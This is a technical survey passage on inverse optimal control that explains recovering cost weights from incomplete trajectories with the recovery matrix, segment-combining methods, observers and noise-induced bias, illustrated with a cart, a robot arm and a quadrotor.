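If the list of features includes the right ones, the true weights and costate together form a nonzero vector that $H$ maps to zero, so the rank of $H$ is at most $r+n-1$.

| Rank of $H$ | Vectors that $H$ sends to zero | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| below $r+n-1$ | at least a plane | the segment may fit several sets of weights |
| $r+n-1$ | a single line | the weights are fixed up to scale |
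| $r+n$ | only the zero vector | no weights on these features fit exactly |

The middle row is the main theorem. When the rank is $r+n-1$, every vector that $H$ sends to zero is a multiple of the true one, so the learner can read the feature weights from the first $r$ entries of any nonzero one. Irrelevant features have weight zero. Jin and colleagues fix the vector's arbitrary sign and length by making the weights add up to 1.

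A matrix can't have a higher rank than its number of rows, so the segment must satisfy

$$l \ge \left\lceil \frac{r+n-1}{m} \right\rceil.$$

For the cart this is $(2+1-1)/1 = 2$ steps, which is why one step was too few and two were enough. A robot arm with two joints has four state variables (two angles and two speeds) and two torques, so with three features it needs at least three steps. Extra features add unknowns, but extra inputs add equations at each step, so an expert with many controls reveals its weights in fewer steps.

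The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary for recovering the weights. Suppose the state includes something the expert can't influence, such as the speed of a lorry ahead that doesn't react to the car behind. The column for that speed in $H_2$ is then zero, so the rank never reaches $r+n-1$, even if the segment determines the weights. The learner can fix this by removing the costate for that speed from the unknowns.

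The bottom row of the table is useful for detecting missing features. Imagine an expert who steers the cart towards 0.1 instead of 0, while the learner's list still contains only $x^2$ and $u^2$. The run is then

$$x_1 = 0.444,\quad x_2 = 0.231,\quad u_1 = -0.556,\quad u_2 = -0.212,\quad u_3 = -0.081.$$

The first two steps give $q/r = 0.344/0.444 = 0.77$, and the rank is 2, as required, so nothing looks wrong yet. But the second and third steps give $0.131/0.231 = 0.57$. With all three steps the rank is 3, which is $r+n$, and no ratio fits. Adding $x$ to the list of features solves the problem, because $(x - 0.1)^2$ is $x^2 - 0.2x$ plus a constant. Three steps then give feature weights in the ratio $1 : 1 : -0.2$.

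The learner can't get this warning from a segment of the minimum length. A matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some nonzero vector to zero whatever the data, so the learner needs at least one more equation before the fit is informative. Even then, full rank doesn't identify the cause, because wrong dynamics, noise or a suboptimal expert can also produce it.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the expert was minimising a sensible cost. The overshooting controller $u_k = -1.5\,x_{k-1}$ isn't optimal for any positive $q$ and $r$, yet its first two steps give $-0.5\,q = 2.25\,r$, or $q/r = -4.5$. All later steps give the same ratio, so the rank stays at 2 however long the learner watches, and only the negative sign shows that something is wrong.

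Redundant features cause the opposite difficulty. In one test, Jin and colleagues gave the learner both $u^2$ and $2u^2$. Either feature, or any mixture of the two, could then explain the same behaviour. Each explanation gives a different vector that $H$ sends to zero for every segment of the trajectory. The rank therefore stopped at 4 when the theorem required 5, and more data can't raise it. When they replaced $2u^2$ with $u^3$, which is irrelevant but not redundant, the rank reached 5.

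In practice the two situations can be hard to tell apart. With $u^3$ on the list and the recording starting at step 28 of 50, the rank stalled for several steps before it rose again. When the rank stalls, the learner may need more data or a shorter list. This weakens the usual advice to include every feature that might matter, because a long list, though more likely to contain the right features, is also more likely to contain two explanations of the same behaviour.

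### Taking in one step at a time

The learner doesn't have to rebuild $H$ when the next point arrives. Jin and colleagues prove that

$$H(t, l+1) = \begin{pmatrix} H_1(t,l) & H_2(t,l) \\[4pt] \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial u_{t+l}}\right)^{\!\top} & \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_{t+l}}\right)^{\!\top} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\[4pt] \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_{t+l}}\right)^{\!\top} & \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t+l}}\right)^{\!\top} \end{pmatrix}.$$

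The left-hand matrix adds the input condition for the new step as $m$ extra rows. The right-hand matrix replaces the unknown $\lambda_{t+l}$ with an expression in the weights and the next costate, $\lambda_{t+l+1}$. This update avoids inverting $F_x$, and the number of unknowns stays at $r+n$ however long the segment becomes. A 100-step task with two state variables and three features has 5 unknowns, compared with 203 when the learner estimates a costate for every step.

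The formula also shows that the rank never falls when the Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$ at the new point is invertible. Adding rows to a matrix can't lower its rank, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change it. For a mechanical system sampled at short intervals, the state barely changes from one step to the next, so the Jacobian is close to the identity and usually invertible.

If the Jacobian is singular, extending the segment can lower the rank, but it doesn't lose any information about the weights. Any weights and costate that satisfy the equations for the longer segment also give a solution for the shorter one, so the set of possible weights can only shrink or stay the same. Extending the segment may lose information about the costate, which the rank also counts.

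A new row raises the rank only if it is linearly independent of the existing rows. A cart resting at its target contributes the row $(0, 0, 1)$ at every step, so the rank stays at 1 however long the segment is.

With real data, the learner can't simply count the rank. Noise, rounding and small departures from optimality make almost any matrix with enough rows full rank, so the learner has to judge whether $H$ is close to rank $r+n-1$. Jin and colleagues divide $H$ by its overall size to get $\bar H$, then compare its two smallest singular values. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches vectors in one particular direction, and it is zero when the matrix sends that direction to zero. Their index is

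$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_2(\bar H)}{\sigma_1(\bar H)},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the smallest singular value and $\sigma_2$ the second smallest. They set $\kappa = 0$ when $\sigma_2 = 0$. With perfect data, $\kappa$ is infinite exactly when the rank is $r+n-1$. With noisy data it is finite, and the learner compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. The whole algorithm is short.

1. Start anywhere in the trajectory and compute $H$ for the first step.
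2. If $\kappa < \gamma$, take in the next step, update $H$ and check again.
3. Once $\kappa \ge \gamma$, stop and choose the weights and costate that minimise $\lVert \bar H\,(\omega, \lambda)\rVert^2$, with the weights adding up to 1.

The preprint also requires the segment to be longer than $(r+n)/m$ steps, so that the learner does not accept a matrix that maps some direction to zero only because it has too few rows.

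A low $\kappa$ can mean that the data are insufficient or that a feature is missing. When the data are insufficient, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are both near zero, but when a feature is missing, both can be well above zero. Their ratio may be the same in either case, so a learner that has waited a long time should check $\sigma_1$ itself. If $\sigma_1$ is large, more data are unlikely to help.

### Tests on a linear system

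Jin and colleagues first tested the method on a linear task with two states, one input and a quadratic cost. Older direct methods had failed on this task when the recording began a few steps late. The preprint and the journal version use different weights and horizons, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.507, 0.845, 0.169 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
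| Length of the task | 100 steps | 50 steps |
| Recovery matrix | about 20 steps | about 4 steps |
| Older conditions, from the start | 25 steps | 30 steps |
| Older conditions, starting two steps later | 60 steps | all the remaining steps |

Four steps is the theoretical minimum for three features, two states and one input, so the journal version had little room to improve. The starting point made little difference to the recovery matrix in either version. In the preprint, however, when the recording began at step 54, the states were so close to zero that rounding caused small fluctuations in the estimated weights.

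They also let the same task run for ever. The learner began watching at step 8 and again recovered the weights after four steps.

### Tests on a robot arm

The second system was a simulated arm with two links, each a metre long and weighing a kilogram. It swung from one resting position to another in 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. The true cost function weighted $\tau_1^2$, $\tau_2^2$ and $\tau_1\tau_2$ by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the torques at the joints. Jin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the trajectory, set $\gamma = 45$ and ran the algorithm from almost every starting step. The error in the last column is the distance between the true weights and the best rescaling of the estimated weights, as a percentage of the length of the true weight vector.

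| Standard deviation of the noise | Average segment needed, % of the trajectory | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 0.04% |
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 0.40% |
| 0.001 | 12.6 | 0.81% |
| 0.01 | 33.8 | 0.85% |
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 0.71% |

More noise mainly increased how much of the trajectory the algorithm needed to observe. The average error stayed below 1% as the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.1, but this result is less impressive because the averages cover only successful runs. At the highest noise level, the algorithm needed 70% of the trajectory, so observation had to start near the beginning, and the method lost much of its advantage over one that needs the complete trajectory.

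The required length also depended on where the segment started. With noise of 0.01, the algorithm needed fewer steps near the beginning and end of the motion, where the trajectory curves more, than in the smooth middle. A segment length that works in one part of a movement may therefore be too short in another, which is a good reason for setting it with the rank test.

In the next test, Jin and colleagues kept the noise at 0.001 and added irrelevant features, all of them products and powers of the torques. The second column below gives the theoretical minimum for each list of features.

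| Features on the list | Shortest possible segment | Average segment needed, % of the trajectory | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 steps | 12.2 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 4 steps | 14.7 | 0.97% |
| 7 | 5 steps | 25.7 | 0.87% |
| 9 | 6 steps | 36.0 | 0.86% |
| 12 | 8 steps | 45.5 | 0.91% |

Adding nine irrelevant features raised the theoretical minimum by five steps but raised the average length needed in practice by about 33. Counting equations is therefore a poor way to estimate how much noisy data a long list of features requires. The errors are harder to interpret because a twofold difference between rows may be chance. The first row repeats the 0.001 row of the noise test, with the same three features and threshold, but its error is half as large.

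A higher threshold $\gamma$ meant the learner needed a longer observation, and it improved accuracy until $\gamma$ reached about 200, after which the gains were small. In all of these tests, the candidate features included the right ones, the learner's model of the arm was exact, and the expert was a numerical solver. The results therefore show that the method tolerates some noise, but not how well it would work on a person's arm movements.

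### When the expert reaches a limit

The recovery matrix also assumes that nothing but the dynamics restricts the expert. Suppose the cart's motor can't push harder than 0.5. From $x_0 = 1$ the best the expert can do is

$$u_1 = -0.5,\quad x_1 = 0.5,\quad u_2 = -0.309,\quad x_2 = 0.191,\quad u_3 = -0.118.$$

The first two steps now give $0.5\,q = 0.191\,r$, or $q/r = 0.38$. This ratio is too low because the learner attributes the effect of the motor's limit to a larger penalty on effort. The second and third steps, where the motor is within its limit, give the correct ratio of 1.

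If the learner knows the limit, it can leave out the input condition at the first step, as Molloy and colleagues do. Chen, Baček and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Dynamic Systems with Inequality Constraints*, address the case where the learner doesn't know the limits, and they allow limits on states as well as inputs. They add an unknown multiplier to each optimality condition:

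$$\lambda_k = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_{k+1} + \nu^x_k, \qquad 0 = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\lambda_k + \nu^u_k.$$

The multipliers $\nu^x_k$ and $\nu^u_k$ are zero while the corresponding variable is strictly inside its limits. With this sign convention, they are positive at an upper limit and negative at a lower one. For the cart, $\nu^u_1 = -0.618$ at the first step, which measures how much the expert would have gained from a stronger motor.

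If the multipliers were free at every step, the learner could explain any behaviour with any weights. Chen and colleagues therefore treat each variable's largest and smallest values in the segment as possible limits, and allow a nonzero multiplier only where the variable takes one of these values. They then choose the weights, costates and multipliers that minimise the sum of squared residuals, keeping every weight between 0 and 1. This problem is convex, so the learner still avoids solving the forward problem. A multiplier clearly different from zero indicates a real limit.

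In simulations of a two-link arm, the method recovered the cost while limits were active, and the multipliers showed which limits were active and when. If a variable stays at one value for the whole segment, the data can't show whether that value is an upper or a lower limit, so Chen and colleagues decide using prior knowledge, such as the neutral position of a human joint.

Their stopping rule, under which the learner extends the segment until the average residual falls below a chosen level, is weaker than the rank test. A very short segment can have zero residual for many different sets of weights, as a single step of the cart does. The rule is therefore safe only if the initial segment is already long enough to determine the weights, and the extra multipliers increase the required length.

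### Continuous time

Many models of physical systems use differential equations instead of discrete time steps. *Derivation of the recovery matrix for continuous-time inverse optimal control problems* (Borum, 2024) extends the recovery matrix to these models, again for incomplete trajectories.

The cart shows what changes. Let the input be its velocity, so that $dx/dt = u$, and let the cost be the integral of $q\,x^2 + r\,u^2$. The optimality conditions become

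$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -2q\,x, \qquad 2r\,u + \lambda = 0.$$

Differentiating the second condition and substituting the first removes the costate:

$$q\,x = r\,\frac{du}{dt}.$$

This is the two-step equation $q\,x_1 = r\,(u_2 - u_1)$ with the difference between inputs replaced by a rate of change. In principle, the learner could infer $q/r$ from an arbitrarily short piece of the motion, as long as the cart isn't already at its target. But it would have to estimate $du/dt$ from recorded inputs, and noise in those inputs distorts the estimate more as the piece gets shorter.

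## Adding segments as they arrive

The recovery matrix handles one unbroken segment. If a camera loses sight of the expert and picks up the motion again later, the learner has two segments. Each ends in its own unknown costate, so every interruption adds $n$ unknowns. Liang and colleagues avoid this by eliminating each segment's costate before combining that segment with the others, so only the weights remain unknown.

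### Removing the costate

For a segment of length $l$, the learner starts from the equation

$$H_1\,\omega + H_2\,\lambda = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the costate just after the segment. Both matrices have $ml$ rows, one for each input in the segment. A row of $H_2$ shows how a small change in that input would move the state just after the segment. The same row of $H_1$ shows how the change would affect the total of each feature within the segment.

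Some combinations of small changes, like the cart's harder push followed by a gentler one, leave the next state unchanged. Each independent combination of this kind gives one equation in the weights alone. Liang and colleagues find all of these equations with a projection, and their full algorithm has four steps.

1. Check that $H_2$ has rank $n$. A segment that passes is data-effective, and the algorithm ignores any segment that fails.
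2. Compute $R = H_1 - H_2(H_2^\top H_2)^{-1}H_2^\top H_1$. This removes from $H_1$ everything that some choice of costate could explain, so the true weights satisfy $R\,\omega = 0$.
3. Add $R^\top R$ to a running matrix $W$, which starts at zero.
4. Choose the weights that minimise $\omega^\top W \omega$ with the first weight fixed at 1.

The cart that steers towards 0.1 shows how segments combine. Its cost has three features, $x^2$, $u^2$ and $x$, with weights $q$, $r$ and $s$ in the ratio $1 : 1 : -0.2$. For two steps of the cart, $H_2$ is a column of ones, and the projection simply subtracts the average from each column of $H_1$. Suppose steps 1 and 2 arrive first, and steps 2 and 3 arrive later from another recording. The two segments give

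$$0.444\,q - 0.344\,r + 0.5\,s = 0, \qquad 0.231\,q - 0.131\,r + 0.5\,s = 0.$$

Neither equation determines the weights, but together they give the right ratio. After both segments, the running matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.501 & -0.366 & 0.675 \\ -0.366 & 0.271 & -0.475 \\ 0.675 & -0.475 & 1.000 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A thousand more segments would change these numbers, but the matrix would still be three by three. The quantity $\omega^\top W\omega$ is the sum of the squared residuals from every segment so far. It is quadratic in the weights, so $r(r+1)/2$ numbers describe it completely, where $r$ is the number of features. With five features, that is 15. The learner can delete each recording once it has updated $W$, and the order in which segments arrive makes no difference.

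Once the recordings are deleted, the learner can't test a new feature on old segments or remove a segment that turns out to be faulty. Overlapping segments count their shared steps twice, which is harmless with perfect data but gives those steps extra influence when the data are noisy.

### How much a segment contributes

A segment of length $l$ gives $ml$ equations, and eliminating its costate uses up $n$ of them. A data-effective segment therefore contributes at most $ml - n$ equations in the weights. Each cut in a recording removes another $n$ equations, so one long segment is more useful than several short ones with the same total length. The two-link arm has four state variables and two inputs, and eight steps of its motion could give the following.

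| Eight steps recorded as | Equations from each segment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| one segment of eight | 12 | 12 |
| two segments of four | 4 | 8 |
| four segments of two | 0 | 0 |
| eight single steps | none (not data-effective) | 0 |

At most $r-1$ of these equations can be independent, because the true weights satisfy them all. The rest can still help average out noise.

A single time point contributes nothing when there are fewer inputs than state variables, because $H_2$ then has too few rows to reach rank $n$. When the numbers are equal, a single point can be data-effective and still contribute nothing. For example, one step of the cart is data-effective, but the projection leaves $R = 0$.

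Data-effectiveness is a poor measure of how informative the data are. For a linear system, $H_2$ depends only on the dynamics and the length of the segment, so a cart parked at its target passes the test whenever a moving cart passes with a segment of the same length. Passing shows only that the expert's inputs could have moved the next state in any direction. However, Liang and colleagues report that segments near the end of the arm's motion, where states and inputs are close to zero, often fail the test.

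The test can also reject useful data. Molloy and colleagues use an aircraft model with three state variables and two inputs, an elevator and a smaller trim tab, in which the tab has exactly half the elevator's effect. Moving the elevator one degree and the tab two degrees the other way would leave the aircraft's motion unchanged. At an optimum, the effects of these two changes on the cost must also cancel, so a single time point determines the ratio between the two input weights, provided neither surface is at its limit. But $H_2$ has rank 1 there instead of 3, so the algorithm would discard the point. A learner could keep such equations by using a pseudoinverse in step 2, which works whatever the rank of $H_2$.

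### The arm and the quadrotor

Liang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 steps of their simulated arm, whose true weights are 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The middle column below shows the sum of $ml - n$ over the segments in each trial.

| Steps observed | Equations, at most | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 10–13, 70–73, 80–83 | 12 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 10–30, 50–51 | 38 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 50–55, 90–92 | 10 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
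| 1–4 | 4 | 7.8, 1.5, 325.1, 1.4, 1 |
| 1–4, 10–13 | 8 | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

Determining five weights up to scale requires four independent equations. Steps 1 to 4 supply four equations, but $R$ has rank 3, so one is redundant, probably because the arm hardly moves in the four milliseconds these steps last. With rank 3, a plane of weights fits the segment perfectly, and the algorithm returned a point on it that gives the second joint's angle far too much weight. Adding steps 10 to 13 raised the rank to 4 and gave the exact answer. The two-step segments in the first and second trials contributed no equations, since $2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$.

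The algorithm gives no warning when the rank is too low, so the learner should first check the two smallest eigenvalues of $W$, just as it would check the singular values of the recovery matrix.

The second system was a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, four inputs and four features: the squared distances of position and velocity from their goals, an attitude error, and the squared thrust. The features' true weights were 2, 1, 1 and 2.

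| Steps observed, of 50 | Equations, at most | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5–40 | 131 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| 5–12, 10–17, 25–45, 20–40 | 180 | 2, 1, 1.06, 1.99 |
| 9–16, 26–39 | 62 | 2, 1, 1.03, 1.99 |
| 1–8, 12–19, 21–41 | 109 | 2, 1, 1, 1.99 |

With four features, three independent equations are enough, so every trial had far more equations than the minimum. Liang and colleagues added no noise, yet the attitude weight was off by 6% in the trial with the most equations. The error could come from small inaccuracies in the simulated optimum or from the formula they used to compute the weights.

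### Solving for the weights

Their formula for the estimate is

$$\hat\omega = \frac{W^{-1}e_1}{e_1^\top W^{-1}e_1}, \qquad e_1 = (1, 0, \dots, 0)^\top.$$

With perfect data and the right features, the true weights satisfy $W\omega = 0$, so $W$ has no inverse. The formula therefore fails exactly when the learner has all the information it needs. On a computer, rounding errors usually make $W$ barely invertible, and the formula may still return nearly the right answer, but a method shouldn't rely on that.

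The proof in the same paper contains a better method. It derives the formula from a larger linear system, in which $W$ has one extra row and column:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & e_1 \\ e_1^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \omega \\ \mu \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the multiplier for the condition that the first weight equals 1. The bordered system has a unique solution when $W$ has rank $r-1$ and the true first weight isn't zero. For the cart that steers towards 0.1, solving the system with the singular $W$ above gives 1, 1 and −0.2. Molloy and colleagues reach the same solution by deleting the first row and column of their matrix and solving for the other unknowns.

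If the true first weight is zero, no rescaling can turn it into 1. Suppose the ordinary cart's feature list starts with an irrelevant feature, so that the true weights are 0, 1 and 1. The bordered system is then singular however many segments the learner adds, and the learner may wait for data that can't help. Noise makes this worse, because it gives the system a solution that depends largely on the noise.

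Molloy and colleagues suggest reordering the features by trial and error. The learner can also fix the length of the weight vector instead of one of its entries. The estimate is then the eigenvector of $W$ with the smallest eigenvalue, and a zero weight causes no difficulty.

### Several learners

Because $W$ is a sum over segments, the segments can come from different observers. If one camera sees the cart's steps 1 and 2 and another sees steps 2 and 3, neither camera's matrix is enough to determine the three weights, but the sum of the two matrices is.

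Jin and Mou (2021) used this additive structure in *Distributed inverse optimal control*. Each learner sees only segments that are insufficient on their own and can communicate only with nearby learners. Together, the learners solve the same least-squares problem with a distributed algorithm, so no central computer has to collect the recordings.

### Learning while the expert acts

The algorithm of Liang and colleagues waits for a segment to end before using it. Molloy and colleagues process each state and input as it arrives. They keep one unknown costate, at the start of the recording, and rearrange the first optimality condition to run forwards in time:

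$$\lambda_{k+1} = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!-\top}\left[\lambda_k - \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top}\!\omega\right].$$

Every later costate is then a known function of the weights and the first costate. The learner adds each step's squared residual to a running matrix with $r+n$ rows and columns. However, the Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$ must be invertible at every step, which the segment equation doesn't require.

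In a simple test, Molloy and colleagues used a system with the cart's dynamics and true weights of 1 and 5. Their method recovered the weights from two steps in 1.2 milliseconds. An older method that processes the whole trajectory took 3.4 milliseconds for ten steps.

Keeping the costate is most useful when the expert reaches a limit. The learner skips the input condition at those steps but still carries the costate through them. The data before and after these steps therefore share the same unknown costate, whereas starting a new segment after the limit would add $n$ unknowns.

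In the aircraft simulation, at least one control was at its limit from step 6 to step 33, and the learner had all five weights from step 35 onwards. Molloy and colleagues varied the limits so that they were active for 19 to 40 steps. In every case, the full method finished sooner than a version that restarted after the controls last left their limits. To bridge the steps where limits are active, the full method needs the state and input throughout, so it can't bridge a gap in the recording.

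Another approach is to predict the expert's behaviour and correct the weights when the prediction is wrong. *Extended Kalman Filtering for Recursive Online Discrete-Time Inverse Optimal Control* (Zhao and Molloy, 2024) does this with the standard engineering filter for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, treating the weights as the hidden quantities. At each step, the filter solves the forward problem for the current weights and compares the predicted state and input with the measured ones. It works even if the learner measures only some of the states or only the inputs.

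But the prediction covers the whole task, so the learner has to know the initial state and when the task will end. It also has to solve a full forward problem at every step, plus a simpler linear-quadratic one to get the derivatives. An earlier filter of this kind typically needed $2r+1$ forward solutions per step for $r$ weights. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends step-by-step updating to cost functions represented by neural networks.

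### Observers

Control engineers often use an observer to estimate parts of a system's state that no sensor measures. An observer is a model that runs alongside the real system and is continually corrected using the difference between its output and the measured output. In *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Self, Coleman and colleagues (2020) also estimate the unknown weights this way, treating them as extra state variables that never change.

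They assume linear dynamics $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ and an endless task with the cost

$$\int_0^\infty \left( x^\top Q_x x + u^\top Q_u u \right) dt.$$

The cost still to come is then $x^\top P x$ for some fixed matrix $P$. At every moment, an optimal expert satisfies

$$2x^\top P(Ax + Bu) + x^\top Q_x x + u^\top Q_u u = 0, \qquad Q_u u + B^\top P x = 0.$$

The first equation requires the remaining cost to fall at the rate at which the expert incurs cost. The second gives the optimal input. Both are linear in the entries of $P$, $Q_x$ and $Q_u$, so the observer can treat their residuals like any other measurement error. Fixing one entry of $Q_u$ sets the scale.

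The costate is $2Px$ at every state, so the matrix $P$ can replace it as the unknown. Separate segments then share the same unknowns, and interruptions no longer reduce the number of equations. For the continuous-time cart, a single moment is enough to find $q/r$, since the equations give $p = -ru/x$ and then $q/r = (u/x)^2$.

This gain comes entirely from the assumption that the task never ends. Suppose $q = r = 1$ but the task will stop in half a second. The optimal cart then moves at a speed of only 0.46 times its distance from the target, because it has little time left to benefit from being closer. From this speed, the observer's equations give $q/r = 0.21$, far below the true value of 1. The segment equation avoids this error because it leaves the costate free.

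### Persistent excitation

The simplest observer of Self and colleagues has no memory and corrects the weights using only the present residuals. It needs a steady supply of information, which engineers call persistent excitation. Let $G(t)$ be the matrix of coefficients in the observer's equations at time $t$. It is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\delta$ such that

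$$\alpha_1 I \;\le\; \int_t^{t+\delta} G(\tau)^\top G(\tau)\, d\tau \;\le\; \alpha_2 I \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 0.$$

The integral is the continuous-time counterpart of adding $R^\top R$ to $W$ over a window of length $\delta$. The lower bound requires every such window, however late it starts, to contain at least a fixed amount of information about every unknown.

An expert who is good at the task usually violates this condition. The original discrete-time cart approaches its target so quickly that each pair of consecutive steps adds only 14.6% as much to $W$ as the pair before. Together, all the later pairs add 17% as much as the first. The first pair is enough for a learner that keeps $W$, but a memoryless observer soon has almost nothing to learn from.

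Self and colleagues therefore also designed an observer with a memory, called a history stack, that stores the estimated states and the inputs from a few past moments (five in their first simulations). The observer uses all of the stored data in every correction. If these data are enough to determine every unknown, the error in the weights stays bounded even after the expert stops moving. The memoryless observer lacks this guarantee and could become unstable.

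The error can reach zero only if new information keeps arriving, because the first entries in the stack contain poor estimates of the unmeasured states. The observer replaces these entries as its estimates improve. In simulations with two and four state variables, the version with a memory converged much faster.

In these simulations, the researchers supplied the excitation by adding a known combination of sine waves to the agent's input, with amplitudes of up to 36 in the two-state example. The learner subtracted this signal to find what the expert would have done. An engineer can add such a signal to a machine's input, but with a human driver or surgeon, the learner has to rely on disturbances that happen anyway and must be able to measure them.

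### When several costs give the same behaviour

The first history-stack observer assumes that the data determine one cost function up to scale, but for some systems they can't. Suppose an expert moves two unconnected carts, each with its own motor. Multiplying all the costs of the second cart by ten changes neither cart's optimal motion, so we can't infer from any recording how much the expert cares about one cart relative to the other. Linearised aircraft models have a similar structure, because the equations for pitching separate from those for rolling and turning.

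Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modified the observer for such systems. They call a solution equivalent if it satisfies the optimality equations and leads to the expert's own feedback law. Write the stacked equations as $\Sigma\theta = b$, with the unknown entries of the three matrices in $\theta$. The earlier observer has to invert $\Sigma^\top\Sigma$, which is singular when there are several solutions. The new one updates its estimate by

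$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt} = K\,\Sigma^\top (b - \Sigma\hat\theta),$$

where $K$ is any positive definite matrix. This reduces the residual until it reaches zero, without requiring a unique solution.

A zero residual implies an equivalent cost only if the stored states span the whole state space and their products $xx^\top$ span all symmetric matrices. The equations must also have a solution, and the estimated input penalty must be invertible. When the observer has to estimate the state as well, Town and colleagues prove that its estimated cost gets as close as desired to an equivalent cost, provided the excitation lasts long enough to refresh the stack.

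The test used a system with three states, three inputs and 14 unknowns, with 20 sine waves added to the input. The estimated feedback law converged to the expert's, but the estimated costs settled at values different from the true ones. The equivalent cost that the observer finds depends on its initial guess. With one entry of the dynamics matrix changed from −0.2 to 1, the system no longer separated into independent parts, and the same observer recovered the true cost up to scale.

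Statisticians usually handle a singular problem with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large estimates. The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, and in the first test ridge regression failed to find an equivalent cost even with all the data. Town and colleagues used the same penalty, but only inside $K$, where it affects how fast the estimate moves but not where the residual vanishes.

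An equivalent cost is enough to predict this expert on this system, but it can fail if the system changes. Learning an objective is worthwhile because it can help predict behavior after such changes. For example, if the two carts later have to share one motor, which cart moves first depends on their relative weight in the cost, which the data did not determine.

### Learning the dynamics too

All these methods except the simplest predictions of a feedback law need a model of the system. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Inverse Optimal Control*, Liang, Hao and Mou (2023) learn both the model and the weights from the same segments. A neural network converts the state into a longer list of quantities that evolve almost linearly, and the derivatives of the learned model replace those of $f$ in the optimality conditions.

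Each new segment improves the model, which changes the equations for all the old segments. The algorithm has to keep every segment and rebuild the equations, so its memory use grows as segments arrive, while that of the 2020 method stays fixed. The convergence proof assumes an infinitely wide network, time between observations that shrinks to zero, and perfect reconstruction of the state.

An expert's behaviour can carry little information about the dynamics. The endless cart always follows $u_k = -0.618\,x_{k-1}$, so its record fits both the true rule $x_k = x_{k-1} + u_k$ and the rule $x_k = 0.382\,x_{k-1}$, in which the input has no effect. The 2023 method excludes such data by assuming that the learned quantities and the inputs vary independently. Disturbances may supply the missing variation, but they also push the expert off the optimal path. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with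 unknown disturbances* (Self, Abudia and Kamalapurkar, 2020) estimates the disturbances first, then uses the estimates to learn the model.

More recent work on linear systems mostly aims for an equivalent cost from the start. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) lets the learner choose the input penalty, then looks for a state penalty that reproduces the expert's feedback law. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps* (2026) also fixes the input penalty in advance, for systems subject to sudden random shocks. Both of its algorithms matched the expert's feedback law in simulation, though the weights they learn can differ from the true ones.

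With one input, fixing the input penalty only sets the scale. With several inputs, an arbitrary choice of penalty may not work, as Jabbari Asl and Uchibe warn. The aircraft expert weights the trim tab twice as heavily as the elevator, and therefore always moves the tab a quarter as far as the elevator. If the learner weights the two controls equally, every optimal controller moves the tab half as far as the elevator, so no state penalty can reproduce the expert's behaviour.

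## Measurement noise

Most of the methods described so far substitute the recorded states and inputs into the optimality conditions as if the sensors were exact. With noisy sensors, the true weights don't satisfy these equations exactly even when the expert is optimal, and the weights that come closest to satisfying them are usually wrong. Adding segments doesn't correct this error, because the estimate converges to the wrong value.

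### A bias that never averages out

Two consecutive steps of the cart give the equation $q\,x_k = r\,d_k$, where $d_k = u_{k+1} - u_k$. Suppose the learner fixes $r = 1$ and pools many segments by choosing the $q$ that minimises the sum of $(q\,\tilde x_k - \tilde d_k)^2$. The tildes mark measured values. If each position reading has an independent error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the true $q$ is 1, the average squared residual approaches

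$$(q-1)^2\,\overline{x^2} + q^2\sigma^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared position. The first term is smallest at the true value, $q = 1$. The second is smallest at $q = 0$, because a smaller weight on position also shrinks the effect of the position errors. The minimum lies in between:

$$\hat q = \frac{\overline{x^2}}{\overline{x^2} + \sigma^2}.$$

With an average $x^2$ of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.01, this is $0.1/0.11 = 0.91$, about 9% too low. Estimates from ten segments scatter around 0.91, and an estimate from a million segments is almost exactly 0.91. A sensor with a tenth of the error would reduce the bias to 0.1%, so it is easy to overlook the problem in simulations with very little noise.

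When $r$ is fixed, errors in the inputs add only a constant, so they cause no bias. If the learner fixes $q$ instead, input errors cause bias and state errors add only a constant. Suppose each input reading also has an error variance of 0.01, which gives $d_k$ an error variance of 0.02. The same recordings then produce different estimates depending on which weight the learner fixes to set the scale.

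| Scale set by | Estimate of $q/r$ (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| $r = 1$ | 0.91 |
| $q = 1$ | 1.20 |
| $q + r = 1$ | 1.05 |
| $q^2 + r^2 = 1$ | 1.05 |

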